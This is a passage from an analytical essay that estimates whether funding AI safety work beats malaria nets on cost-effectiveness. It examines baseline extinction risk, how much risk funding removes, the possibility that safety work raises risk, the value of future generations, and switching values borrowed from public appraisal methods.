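Nobody can measure how many percentage points of risk the community removes. Sempere reasons that its effect is not completely insignificant, and so is above 0.01 points, and that it is definitely below 5, which makes 2 a reasonable upper limit. These bounds are intuitions about the quantity the calculation is meant to estimate. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the figure could be higher. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes in one of its models that 350 people have cut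 the risk by 10 percentage points, five times Sempere's upper limit. In that model, the average member of the field removes 286 millionths of existential risk. In two other models in the same post, an additional person removes 49 millionths and 10 millionths, respectively.

The risk removed also depends on the baseline risk. Someone who agrees with the 2022 superforecasters that the remaining risk of extinction is 0.38% could accept Sempere's figure of 2 percentage points only if they believed that the field had already eliminated 84% of the original risk. Someone who thinks p is low should therefore reject the top of the range.

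Even with the inputs settled, a funder can misread the output. Sempere's simulation has a median cost of $26.7 million per basis point of extinction risk and a mean of $94 billion. The mean is so large because the field achieved almost nothing in some simulated cases, so the cost per basis point in those cases is nearly infinite. An expected value calculation should instead use the average number of basis points that a given sum buys, which in the same simulation is 0.136 for $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point. At $5,000 per life, a basis point is worth up to $4 billion, because it represents 800,000 expected deaths. A funder who relied on the $94 billion mean would therefore choose malaria nets, even though AI safety is the better choice at $7.4 million.

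That $4 billion is the right ceiling only for choosing between AI safety and malaria nets. Sempere argues that a funder choosing between two AI safety projects should look for the cheapest basis point, and compares using the $4 billion ceiling there to paying $6,000 for headphones because they are worth that much, when excellent ones cost less than $500.

The table applies both methods to the running example, with p at 5% and 8 billion lives at stake.

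| Assumption about the $100 million | Share of the risk removed (f) | Margin over malaria prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.1% | 20 to 1 |
| 1% per doubling, total effort $1 billion | 0.14% | 28 to 1 |
| 5% per doubling, total effort $1 billion | 0.7% | 140 to 1 |
| 10% per doubling, total effort $1 billion | 1.4% | 290 to 1 |
| 1% per doubling, total effort $10 billion | 0.014% | 3 to 1 |
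| 5% per doubling, total effort $10 billion | 0.07% | 15 to 1 |
| 10% per doubling, total effort $10 billion | 0.15% | 30 to 1 |
| Whole field, $1.25 billion per basis point | 0.016% | 3 to 1 |
| Whole field, $26.7 million per basis point | 0.75% | 150 to 1 |
| Whole field, $1.8 million per basis point | 11% | 2,200 to 1 |

The whole-field rows overstate the effect of the next $100 million, because they assume it will match the average effect of all past work. If each doubling of total spending has removed the same amount of risk, and that total has grown from $1 million to $1 billion, the next $100 million would remove only about a seventh as much risk per dollar as the average. The median margin would then drop from 150 to about 21.

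The AI programme beats malaria nets in every row. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rest on the assumption that the work does some good.

### Why f is harder to pin down than p

Thousands of AI researchers have answered a survey about p, but no survey of similar size has asked what share of the risk a given amount of funding would remove. Forecasters have a track record on other questions about AI, though not a very helpful one. Nobody has a track record of predicting how much safety programmes reduce existential risk, because no such question has ever resolved.

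Researchers disagree about what to count. Dollars and people are easy to add up, but they measure inputs. Papers, insights, meetings with policymakers and hours of mentoring are closer to results, and Sempere recommends estimating them. But to compare a programme that produces papers with one that trains people, a grantmaker has to decide how many papers a trained researcher is worth, which requires the same judgement about f that counting was meant to avoid.

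Experiments could help with the intermediate steps. Sempere suggests comparing applicants who barely got into a research fellowship with those who barely missed out, as economists do with exam cut-offs. If the first group went on to do much more safety research, the fellowship probably made a difference to their careers. The comparison would not show how much safer their research made anyone. Few organisations in the field have tried even such limited comparisons.

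Dividing credit is another difficulty. Suppose five groups avert a catastrophe, and the work of all five was necessary. Each can truthfully say that it averted the catastrophe, and a funder who adds up their claims will count five catastrophes averted instead of one. Economists have a formal solution, the Shapley value, which averages each group's contribution over every order in which the groups could have joined. But calculating it requires knowing what would have happened with every possible combination of groups. As a rough substitute, Sempere scales an estimate down in proportion to the number of people whose help the result needed.

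People disagree widely about what the field has achieved. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), a former journalist who now works at Coefficient Giving admits they were wrong to dismiss concern about AI in 2015. A commenter replied that the worriers may have been right about AI and still changed little. The commenter argued that companies would have studied how their models work internally anyway, because customers don't want a black box. Defenders of the field pointed to government safety institutes, independent testing groups such as METR, and training programmes that brought in talented people. Another commenter noted that these are all intermediate steps, and that the sceptic had questioned both whether such steps help and whether they would have happened anyway.

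One participant did a rough search of citations to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It put Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI well ahead of the rest. The participant compared this order with the companies' safety ratings. If commercial demand alone drove the research, there would be no particular reason to expect the companies that worry most about safety to lead it. The search offers some support for the view that safety concerns changed what companies did, but citation counts don't measure what share of existential risk the research removed. As one defender observed, AI has not yet been capable of causing an existential catastrophe, so nobody can point to one that the field has prevented.

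### When safety work raises the risk

Sempere assumes a lower limit above zero for f, but doubts that assumption elsewhere in the same piece. The community's overall effect may have been harmful, which would make f negative.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano worked on it as a step towards aligning AI with human intentions, and it later helped turn language models into popular products. In the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano argued that imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, works nearly as well. A participant in the discussion added that the team behind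 ChatGPT would have developed RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety work. If that is right, the work may have sped AI up only a little. But in that case anything good about RLHF would also have arrived without the funding, which weakens the case for the benefits too.

*What just happened?* makes the same criticism of a decade of research rather than one technique, arguing that alignment researchers advanced AI so much that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's estimate, likewise believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell. He also suspects, with less confidence, that work on today's models crowds out the long-term research that far more capable systems will require.

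Warnings about AI can also advertise it. People who worried early about AI helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sempere thinks these companies' success attracted less scrupulous imitators. This may be the most damaging part of the field's history, but it matters less for the next grant because governments and investors already know that AI is powerful. Commercial acceleration is still a risk, since a new technique that makes models more reliable can bring forward the release of a more dangerous model.

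Safety work could also reassure people who ought to be alarmed. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* pointed out that researchers have reasons to speak well of their field and employers, which could give decision-makers a false sense of safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, made a harsher version of this argument in a comment on Hazem's post. He thinks it is very hard for safety work to have no effect, because useless work does harm by taking up attention and exaggerated results feed false hope.

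Even sound safety research could increase risk if only some companies use it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that, without regulation, cautious companies will adopt new safeguards and slow down while reckless ones pull ahead. The reckless companies then attract more investment, and their better models help them build the next generation faster. The argument fails if safeguards barely disadvantage the companies that use them or if customers prefer safer products, and the paper concedes that either could be true. It also fails if reckless companies adopt enough of the research to become safer than they would have been. The paper recommends spending more on advocacy and policy.

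That remedy could also raise the risk instead of lowering it. According to a comment under *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, Luke Muehlhauser, who has led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, said that almost all the AI governance interventions he looked into were as likely to do harm as good. A grantmaker can still do well by funding the exceptions, but a donor who picked such projects at random would have little reason to expect a positive f.

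In the running example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the programme removes 0.1% of the risk and a 30% chance that it adds the same amount. (Rethink Priorities' model of a small AI safety project also has 30% as its default chance of harm, though only for the few cases in which the project has any effect.) The expected f is then

0.7 × 0.1% − 0.3 × 0.1% = 0.04%

The programme now saves an expected 160,000 lives instead of 400,000, at $625 per life, which makes it 8 times as cost-effective as malaria prevention rather than 20 times. On the simplest reading, funding it has about a 1 in 28,600 chance of saving everyone and about a 1 in 66,700 chance of killing everyone. A donor who thinks causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one will object to that gamble more than its expected value suggests.

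The result depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. If the harm is twice as large as the benefit, f drops to 0.01% and the margin to 2. Doubts about the sign compound doubts about the baseline risk. With p at the superforecasters' 0.38%, a 30% chance of harm as large as the benefit cuts the margin from 1.5 to 0.6, so the donor should choose malaria nets.

A funder can avoid some of this loss by choosing projects carefully, if it can recognise the harmful ones in advance. If 70 of 100 equally expensive projects each reduce the risk by some amount and the other 30 each increase it by the same amount, declining half of the harmful ones and spreading the money over the remaining 85 projects would raise the expected f from 0.04% to about 0.065%. Sempere considers interpretability a fairly safe choice on these grounds, though funding it would still draw attention to AI. Dickens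 thinks choosing the right subject is not enough, and that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why past safety work did harm and how to avoid doing the same.

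## How much is lost if humanity does not survive

The running example treats the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive as the whole loss from an AI catastrophe. Many people who work on AI safety think most of the loss would lie in the future, because extinction would also prevent all later lives. Depending on how long humanity would otherwise last, counting those lives can multiply V by ten or by many billions. The difference matters to a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets.

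### A future with constant risk

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of the value of survival, which another philosopher, David Thorstad, develops in *High risk, low reward*. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction from all causes together, r. Nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

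v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through is worth this century's v plus the same future as before, v(1 − r) / r, and these add up to v / r. The value of the programme is therefore

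f × r × v / r = f × v

Removing 1% of this century's risk is worth a hundredth of a century whether the risk, r, is 20% or 0.2%. When r is higher, there is more risk to remove, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly.

This is surprising, because people usually argue for work on extinction risk by saying that the risk is high. If a programme lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction of the risk, a high risk even weakens the case. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 50 years when the risk is 0.2% and only six months when it is 20%.

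AI is only one possible cause of extinction. If it contributes p to a total risk of r, removing a fraction f of the AI risk is worth f × p × v / r. In the running example, p is 5% and f is 0.1%, so with a total risk of 20% per century the programme is worth 0.00025 centuries, or about nine days of human existence. For 8 billion people, that is 200 million years of life, at 50 cents per year. The malaria benchmark of $5,000 per life is equivalent to $100 per year if each child saved lives another 50 years. So even if humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, counting future people makes the programme 200 times as cost-effective as malaria nets, up from 20 times.

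### The time of perils

If extinction risk is the same in every century, a programme that reduces it only in this century can't be worth more than one century of human existence. It can be worth much more only if the danger passes. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. According to the time of perils hypothesis, extinction risk is high now and will become very low if humanity survives this period.

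Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century. Surviving this century then gives an expected future of 10,000 centuries, including this one. Removing 1% of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 0.002 × 10,000 = 20 centuries. If the risk were 20% in every century, the same reduction would be worth 0.01 centuries. This 2,000-fold difference comes entirely from the assumed risk in later centuries, which nobody can check before deciding where to give.

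The danger also has to pass quickly. The table uses the formula in *High risk, low reward* to show the value, in centuries, of removing 1% of this century's risk if the risk stays at 20% for a while and then falls.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
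| 0.01% | 20 | 16 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

If the danger lasts 20 centuries, humanity has only about a 1% chance of reaching safety, so surviving the present century achieves little.

The usual argument that risk is high now is that people have invented technologies that could destroy humanity. Future technologies will probably be more powerful, so the same argument suggests that the risk will rise. Tarsney adds in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of the risks that worry people today.

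Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting as one instead of as rival nations. *High risk, low reward* replies that many countries contain at least 5% of the world's population. A united humanity would therefore have at most 20 times as many people to protect as each of these countries has now, but the safest row of the table requires risk to fall by a factor of 2,000.

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, as people become richer, they value further consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety and the risk of extinction falls towards zero. But the risk in this model comes from consumption, while the people most worried about extinction blame new technology. The model also assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, and many of the same people think it spends far too little.

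AI itself might end the danger if a very capable system that shared human aims could manage all the other risks. *High risk, low reward* sets this possibility aside as too large a subject for one paper. This version of the hypothesis is probably the most relevant to AI safety, because a single technology would create the danger and then remove it. But it also links V to p, because someone who doubts that AI will ever be powerful enough to destroy humanity has the same reason to doubt that it could protect humanity for a million years.

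### Thorstad's three charges

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) tests published estimates against this kind of model and argues that they mix up two measures of risk, leave out other dangers, and overestimate the future population.

The charge about measures of risk concerns an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, the future contains 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom concluded that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this must be a reduction in cumulative risk, the chance that extinction happens at any time in those billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below two in a million. Many people who worry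 about extinction put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, around 100,000 times higher. A reduction that sounds tiny therefore requires ten million extremely safe centuries, and people alive today have little control over most of them.

Thorstad reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity calculation to show what happens when an estimate ignores other dangers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe, and assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, even if the programme lowers biological risk in every future century. If it lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000, far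 above the $100 benchmark. At a total risk of 1% per century, that cost is still $1,800 to $5,000.

The overall increase at 20% is a factor of 2,000, the same as in the time of perils example, because both compare a future of 10,000 centuries with one of five. An AI estimate that assumed 10,000 safe centuries would shrink by the same factor, but its conclusion might be more likely to hold after the correction. The biosecurity model puts the biological risk at no more than 0.014% per century, while the running example puts the AI risk at 5% and assumes that $100 million can remove 0.1% of that risk.

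Thorstad objects that many population estimates count how many people a place could support instead of how many will probably live there. William MacAskill, another philosopher, imagined Earth having a population of 10 billion for 500 million years. But women now have an average of about 2.3 children, down from more than five in 1965, and demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking by 2100. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Adding 30 billion people to the 8 billion now alive would multiply V by less than five.

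Groups that have many children might eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. The projection also covers only biological humans. If computers can support conscious minds, and people or AI systems choose to create them in large numbers, human birth rates will be a poor guide to the size of the future population.

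### How much a small chance of safety restores

Critics of Thorstad's paper accept much of the arithmetic but object to the word "mistakes". Bostrom's estimate allows for humanity becoming very safe, while Thorstad's calculations assume that the danger continues. Choosing the more hopeful of these assumptions about the future is not a mathematical error. Bostrom's estimate also requires only some chance that ten million centuries will be safe for other reasons, so the funded project does not have to make them safe itself.

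Even a small chance of surviving for a very long time can greatly increase humanity's expected lifespan. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years. If humanity has a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long, that chance alone adds 1.25 million years to its expected lifespan, more than the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes a similar argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity can ever reach a state of almost no risk, and only a 10% chance that it would get there after averting today's danger. The value of averting the danger then falls by a factor of about 100, which is small compared with the numbers in most estimates of the future.

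In the time of perils example, someone who gives a 10% chance to a safe future after this century and a 90% chance to a constant 20% risk should value removing 1% of this century's risk at about two centuries. That is a tenth of the 20 centuries it would be worth if a safe future were certain, but 200 times its value under constant risk. To stay near the constant-risk value, the chance of a safe future would have to be well below 1 in 2,000, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify so much confidence.

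Uncertainty about the annual risk of extinction raises humanity's expected lifespan even if the risk never changes. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that Nicholas Stern's rate of 0.1% per year is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, humanity's expected lifespan is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. Averaging the two rates first would give only about 1,800 years.

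These replies change the argument as well as the number. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post pointed out that the original case needed only dangerous technology and a large future. The revised case also needs some technology, presumably AI, that can remove nearly all other risks. People who do not expect superintelligence have little reason to accept that, and the commenter thought the extra assumptions would put off many funders.

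Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to futures with 10⁵² people or even infinitely many. Another commenter replied that a remote possibility of infinite value remains whatever one does, so if it gives one choice infinite expected value, it does the same for every other choice. Such a possibility therefore gives a donor no reason to prefer AI safety to malaria nets.

### How value grows and how long protection lasts

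So far, every century has been assigned the same value. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán lets value grow from year to year and varies how long a programme's effect lasts. The calculation tracks the risk year by year, multiplies each year's value by the chance that humanity survives to that year, and compares the totals with and without the programme.

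The table shows the results for a programme that removes 0.01% of extinction risk for five years. The unit is one year of the world as it was in 2023.

| How the value of a year changes | Constant risk | Time of perils |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.0005 | 0.009 |
| In proportion to time | 0.003 | 0.9 |
| With the square of time | 0.025 | 180 |
| With the cube of time | 0.34 | 55,000 |
| Rapid growth up to a ceiling | 180 | 8,600 |

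Growth with the cube of time could describe a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions, since the volume it occupies grows that way. This growth multiplies the value of the programme by almost 700 if the risk is constant and by about 6 million in the time of perils scenario. Most of the growth comes late, so it adds much more value if humanity is likely to survive that long. Someone who is optimistic about both growth and safety will therefore estimate a far higher value than someone optimistic about only one.

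The duration of the effect matters less, though still a good deal. With constant risk and no growth, a cut that lasts one year is worth 0.0001 years, which is the f × v result with a year in place of a century. A cut that lasts 50 years is worth 0.0047 years, one that lasts 500 is worth 0.03, and one that lasts 2,000 is worth 0.044. Each extra year adds less than the one before because humanity is less likely to reach it. According to *High risk, low reward*, even removing 10% of a 20% risk in every century forever would be worth only five ninths of a century.

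Muñoz Morán gives the example of a law restricting computing power for AI that a new government is likely to repeal after five years. A shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years, but according to the report, few programmes are likely to reduce risk for more than 50. Politics and technology change, and someone else might have taken the same step a few years later anyway.

Even if no effect lasts longer than 50 years, the estimates run from 0.0001 years to about 550,000 years for the same 0.01% cut. Muñoz Morán counts a year of the present world as 8 billion people at 0.85 years of healthy life each, so the low estimate is about 680,000 healthy years. At $100 per healthy year, a donor comparing the programme with malaria nets should be willing to pay up to $68 million for the cut. Whether $68 million would be enough depends on f, which these assumptions about the future don't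 help to estimate.

### Staying on Earth or settling other stars

Tarsney asks how stable the distant future has to be for a donation that reduces extinction risk to do more good than one to global health. Tarsney compares $1 million spent on making humanity more likely to survive the next thousand years with a benchmark of $1 million of health spending, which buys 10,000 years of healthy life.

Tarsney chooses a deliberately low figure for what a million dollars achieves. If everyone on Earth worked only on humanity's survival for a thousand years, they could surely raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by about 2 in 100 trillion.

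After the thousand years, some event may cancel the difference the donation made. Humanity might die out from another cause, or, if humanity had already died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. Tarsney assumes that such events occur at a constant yearly rate and calculates how low that rate must be for the donation to beat the benchmark.

In the steady state model, people stay on Earth and humanity produces 6 billion years of healthy life each year. Multiplying this by 2 in 100 trillion gives 0.00012 expected healthy years for every year that the difference lasts. Reaching 10,000 takes about 83 million years, so the donation falls short of the benchmark if disrupting events happen more than once every 83 million years.

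In the cubic growth model, humanity starts to settle other stars after a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people, and the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. The donation now does more good than the benchmark if disrupting events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If they happen once every 100,000 years, it does about 33,000 times as much good.

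| Model | Highest yearly rate at which the donation wins | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| Steady state | 0.000000012 | 83 million years |
| Cubic growth | 0.000135 | 7,400 years |
| Cubic growth with slower settlement | 0.0000145 | 69,000 years |
| Steady state with more generous inputs | 0.006 | 170 years |

The figure for slower settlement comes from Thorstad, who thinks colonists would spend about a thousand years filling one planet before they had much reason to move on to the next. Tarsney's generous version of the steady state model assumes that $1 million raises the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion and that future life on Earth is worth 100 times as much per year as life today.

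The steady state threshold is so demanding mainly because Tarsney assumes the donation reduces risk by so little. In the running example, $1 million removes 5 in 10 million of the risk of catastrophe, which is 25 million times Tarsney's figure. Even if only one in ten of the worlds that the programme saves from AI lasted the thousand years, the programme would still beat the benchmark with civilisation disrupted every 34 years after that. A donor who accepts the running example's p and f therefore has little need to worry about the stability of the distant future, though they would need to worry a great deal if they preferred Tarsney's figure.

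Tarsney thinks nobody should settle on a single rate. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle space, and then a 1 in 1,000 chance that disrupting events happen no more than once every million years, the donation is worth at least 47 times the benchmark. The conclusion depends on a one-in-a-million future, and some donors refuse to act on such small probabilities. The probabilities are also open to dispute, and one reviewer of the paper suggested that the chance of some of Tarsney's more extravagant futures could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

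Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, responding to an earlier draft, object that Tarsney counts disrupting events only after a thousand years. A sceptic who doubts that anyone can predict the effects of their actions ten years ahead won't grant that a donation makes a difference for a thousand. This objection is fair against plans to shape distant institutions, but it has less force against preventing extinction. Humanity has to survive the next ten years to survive the next thousand, and we can know that without forecasting anything in between.

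Friedman and colleagues also point out that Tarsney assumes space settlement would be good on average. If some settled worlds are full of suffering, a larger future could be worse than a smaller one.

### Whether the future is good

The calculations so far give survival a positive value. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) argues that people may be unable to tell whether the future will be good or bad on balance. Reasons for optimism include longer lives, far fewer childhood deaths from infection, and the moral weight many societies now give to groups they once ignored. But economic and political forecasts become unreliable within about ten years, and estimates of the future's value assume that life will stay good for millions of years. Future animals or digital minds could also outnumber humans, and nobody knows what their lives would be like.

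If there is no reason to think a good future more likely than an equally large bad one, the two cancel and the expected value of the long-term future is zero. The only remaining loss is to people alive when the catastrophe happens. Kruus puts this at 400 billion years of life, or 50 years for each of 8 billion people. If only this loss counts, the $250 billion biosecurity programme costs at least $3,125 per year of life saved, even in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's most favourable model, which makes it less cost-effective than malaria nets. The running example's AI programme costs $5 per year of life saved and is still 20 times as cost-effective as the nets, because it is assumed to remove more risk per dollar than the biosecurity programme.

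Possible good and bad futures must cancel almost exactly for the long-term future to have little effect on the estimate. Suppose humanity will last 10,000 centuries with 8 billion people alive at a time, and that the whole future will be either good or equally bad. If the chance of a good future is 50.01% instead of 50%, the future adds four times as much value as the remaining lives of everybody now alive. If the chance is 49.99%, the future subtracts the same amount, and preventing extinction does more harm than good.

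Tarsney considers an exact balance an improbable coincidence. That is a good reason to doubt that the expected value is zero, but it does not show whether the value is positive or negative. In reply to a similar worry, Kruus says that for every possible utopia there is an equally plausible dystopia. This seems too strong, since people generally try to make their lives better and might succeed. But even thinking good futures slightly more likely requires a judgement about the character of people, or their successors, thousands of years from now. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* holds that all such judgements rest on intuitions that the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines.

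The doubt also affects what a donor might want AI safety money to do. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. If many futures lie in between, improving humanity's future could matter as much as ensuring its survival. Tarsney notes that research on giving AI systems the right values might both make survival more likely and raise the quality of life for those who survive. An estimate that counts only survival would then undervalue the research.

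### Counting only people now alive

A donor can avoid the dispute by leaving future generations out. Friedman and colleagues do this, using a median age of 30 and a life expectancy of 70, so that the average person has about 40 years left. For 8 billion people, this makes V 320 billion years of life. The running example's programme reduces the chance of losing them by 0.005 percentage points, which saves an expected 16 million years at $6.25 each. This makes it 16 times as cost-effective as malaria nets, compared with 20 times when every life counts equally. The ratio is lower because malaria nets mostly save small children, who have more years left to live.

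The table compares this figure with the same programme's value if future people count too. It leaves out the long-run effects of malaria nets, such as the descendants of the children they save. Including those effects would narrow these margins.

| What the catastrophe would destroy | Cost per year of life | Margin over malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining lives of people now alive | $6.25 | 16 to 1 |
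| Those lives and 30 billion future lives of 70 years | $0.83 | 120 to 1 |
| A future with 20% risk in every century | $0.50 | 200 to 1 |
| The same future, with a 1% chance that risk falls to 0.01% after this century | $0.02 | 4,200 to 1 |
| A future in which risk certainly falls to 0.01% after this century | $0.00025 | 400,000 to 1 |

For anyone who thinks the future will be at least neutral on average, counting only people now alive gives a lower bound on what would be lost. Someone who expects the future to be bad would put the value of survival lower, possibly below zero. For everyone else, a programme that beats malaria nets when only people now alive are counted also beats them when future people are included, so the donor does not have to decide whether the time of perils is real or whether people will settle other stars.

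The bound still depends on p and f. Like the count of whole lives, it favours malaria nets at the 0.12% that the sceptics gave after the 2023 debate. A donor who accepts that figure but also counts future people would get a margin of almost 5, even with a 20% extinction risk every century.

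## Finding the value at which the decision changes

A donor who cannot find out the baseline risk, p, can still work out how low it would have to be for malaria nets to be the better choice. That figure is the switching value of p when the other inputs stay the same. Calculating it requires no new evidence about AI. The donor then only has to judge whether p is above or below that value, which is easier than estimating p.

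### Switching values in public appraisal

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to appraising spending proposals, requires British officials to calculate switching values for the option they prefer. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) gives the example of an invented project, Willow, which costs £2 million to set up. Adjusted for inflation and for how far in the future they fall, Willow's benefits over five years are worth £3,540,000 and its running costs are £958,000. The project therefore stops being worthwhile if the set-up cost reaches £2,582,000, an overrun of 29%.

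Comparing switching values can show which input to check first. Equipment makes up about £375,000 of Willow's running costs, so that cost would have to rise by about 155% to cancel the project's net benefit of £582,000. An official with time to check either the equipment costs or the set-up cost, but not both, should check the set-up cost.

The official also needs to know how large an overrun is plausible. For buildings and roads, past projects provide a guide. HM Treasury suggests adding up to 66% to the estimated cost of an unusual civil engineering project, because officials tend to be too optimistic. If Willow were a project of that kind, an overrun of 29% would be quite possible. A funder of AI safety can calculate a switching value just as exactly, but has no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the plausible range.

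Officials also use the method for benefits they can't price, such as national security. They calculate how much the benefit would have to be worth to justify the cost, then say whether that is likely. In the United States this is called break-even analysis, and Circular A-4, the federal guidance on regulation, recommends it for benefits that agencies can't quantify. A 2023 revision extended it to catastrophes, suggesting that an agency could calculate how much a rule would have to reduce the probability of a disaster to justify its cost. The government rescinded the revision in January 2025 and went back to the 2003 version, which still recommends break-even analysis.

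### The switching values in the running example

For a donor choosing between the $100 million AI programme and malaria nets, the programme is better if it saves more than 20,000 expected lives. With 8 billion lives at stake, p × f must be greater than

20,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000025

This is a fortieth of a basis point, and the programme in the running example removes half a basis point. The table shows how much each input could change before the donor should choose the nets.

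| Input | Value in the running example | Switching value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk (p) | 5% | 0.25% |
| Relative risk reduction (f) | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Lives at stake (V) | 8 billion | 400 million |
| Cost of the programme | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Cost per life saved by the alternative | $5,000 | $250 |

Every input's switching value differs from its original value by a factor of 20, because the formula multiplies or divides by each input once. Unlike Willow's, these switching values alone don't show which input matters most. That depends on how much of each input's plausible range lies beyond its switching value.

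The AI researchers' median forecast of p (5%), the AI experts' (3%) and the superforecasters' (0.38%) are all above 0.25%, so a donor who trusts any of these groups should choose the AI programme. Only the sceptics in the 2023 debate, at 0.12%, were below that value. Even a donor who finds the sceptics much more convincing should usually fund the programme, because the estimate depends on the donor's average p. Giving the sceptics' figure a weight of 97% and the researchers' figure 3% still produces an average of 0.27%, so the donor has to be almost certain that the sceptics are right to prefer the nets because of p alone.

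With so much room for error, a conclusion can hold even if p is badly wrong. Hazem's career calculator mistakenly used a p of 0.75% instead of 25%, and still valued a new AI safety researcher's work at $5.1 million a year in donations to GiveWell's charities. The result is proportional to p, so correcting the error strengthens the conclusion, and p would have to fall to about 0.015% before someone able to donate $100,000 a year should choose donating instead. Hazem now endorses the post only as a demonstration that these careers have a high impact even on sceptical assumptions. The post shows that the choice is insensitive to p, but it doesn't establish a minimum impact. Even the most sceptical value that Hazem reports trying for the effect of research, removing 3% of the risk per doubling of effort, assumes that the research works, and the model leaves out the possibility that it does harm.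 The result also depends on where the donations would go. One reader pointed out that a donor who gave to AI safety instead could match the researcher with far less than $1 million a year.

Plausible values of f fall on both sides of 0.005%. If each doubling of effort removes 1% of the risk and total effort will reach $10 billion, the $100 million removes 0.014%. But if there is a 70% chance that another funder would have paid for the same work, f drops to 0.0043% and the donor should choose the nets. The most pessimistic estimate based on the whole field, $1.25 billion per basis point, gives an f of 0.016%. If the next $100 million does only a seventh as much good per dollar as past spending, f is 0.0023%, which is also below 0.005%.

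Doubt about the sign of f can also change the decision. Suppose the programme will either remove 0.1% of the risk or add 0.1%. The expected value of f is above 0.005% only if the programme has more than a 52.5% chance of helping. A donor who thinks the programme is as likely to do harm as good should therefore choose the nets, however high p is.

A low p also leaves less room for error about f. If p is the superforecasters' 0.38%, the switching value of f rises from 0.005% to 0.066%, so an f of 0.05% would no longer be enough.

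### What else the money could do

Replacing the superforecasters' p with the AI researchers' p multiplies the estimate by 13, but the choice of benchmark can make a much larger difference. Even among GiveWell's top charities, changing the benchmark to vitamin A supplements, at $3,500 per life, raises the switching value of p from 0.25% to 0.36%, just below the superforecasters' figure.

The economist Charles Jones writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that policymakers in the United States value an existing life at around $10 million. An agency that would pay that much per life, and counted lives everywhere, should fund the programme unless p is below about 1 in 800,000. That threshold is 2,000 times lower than the switching value for a donor who could buy malaria nets. The median estimates from experts and superforecasters were both far higher than 1 in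 800,000.

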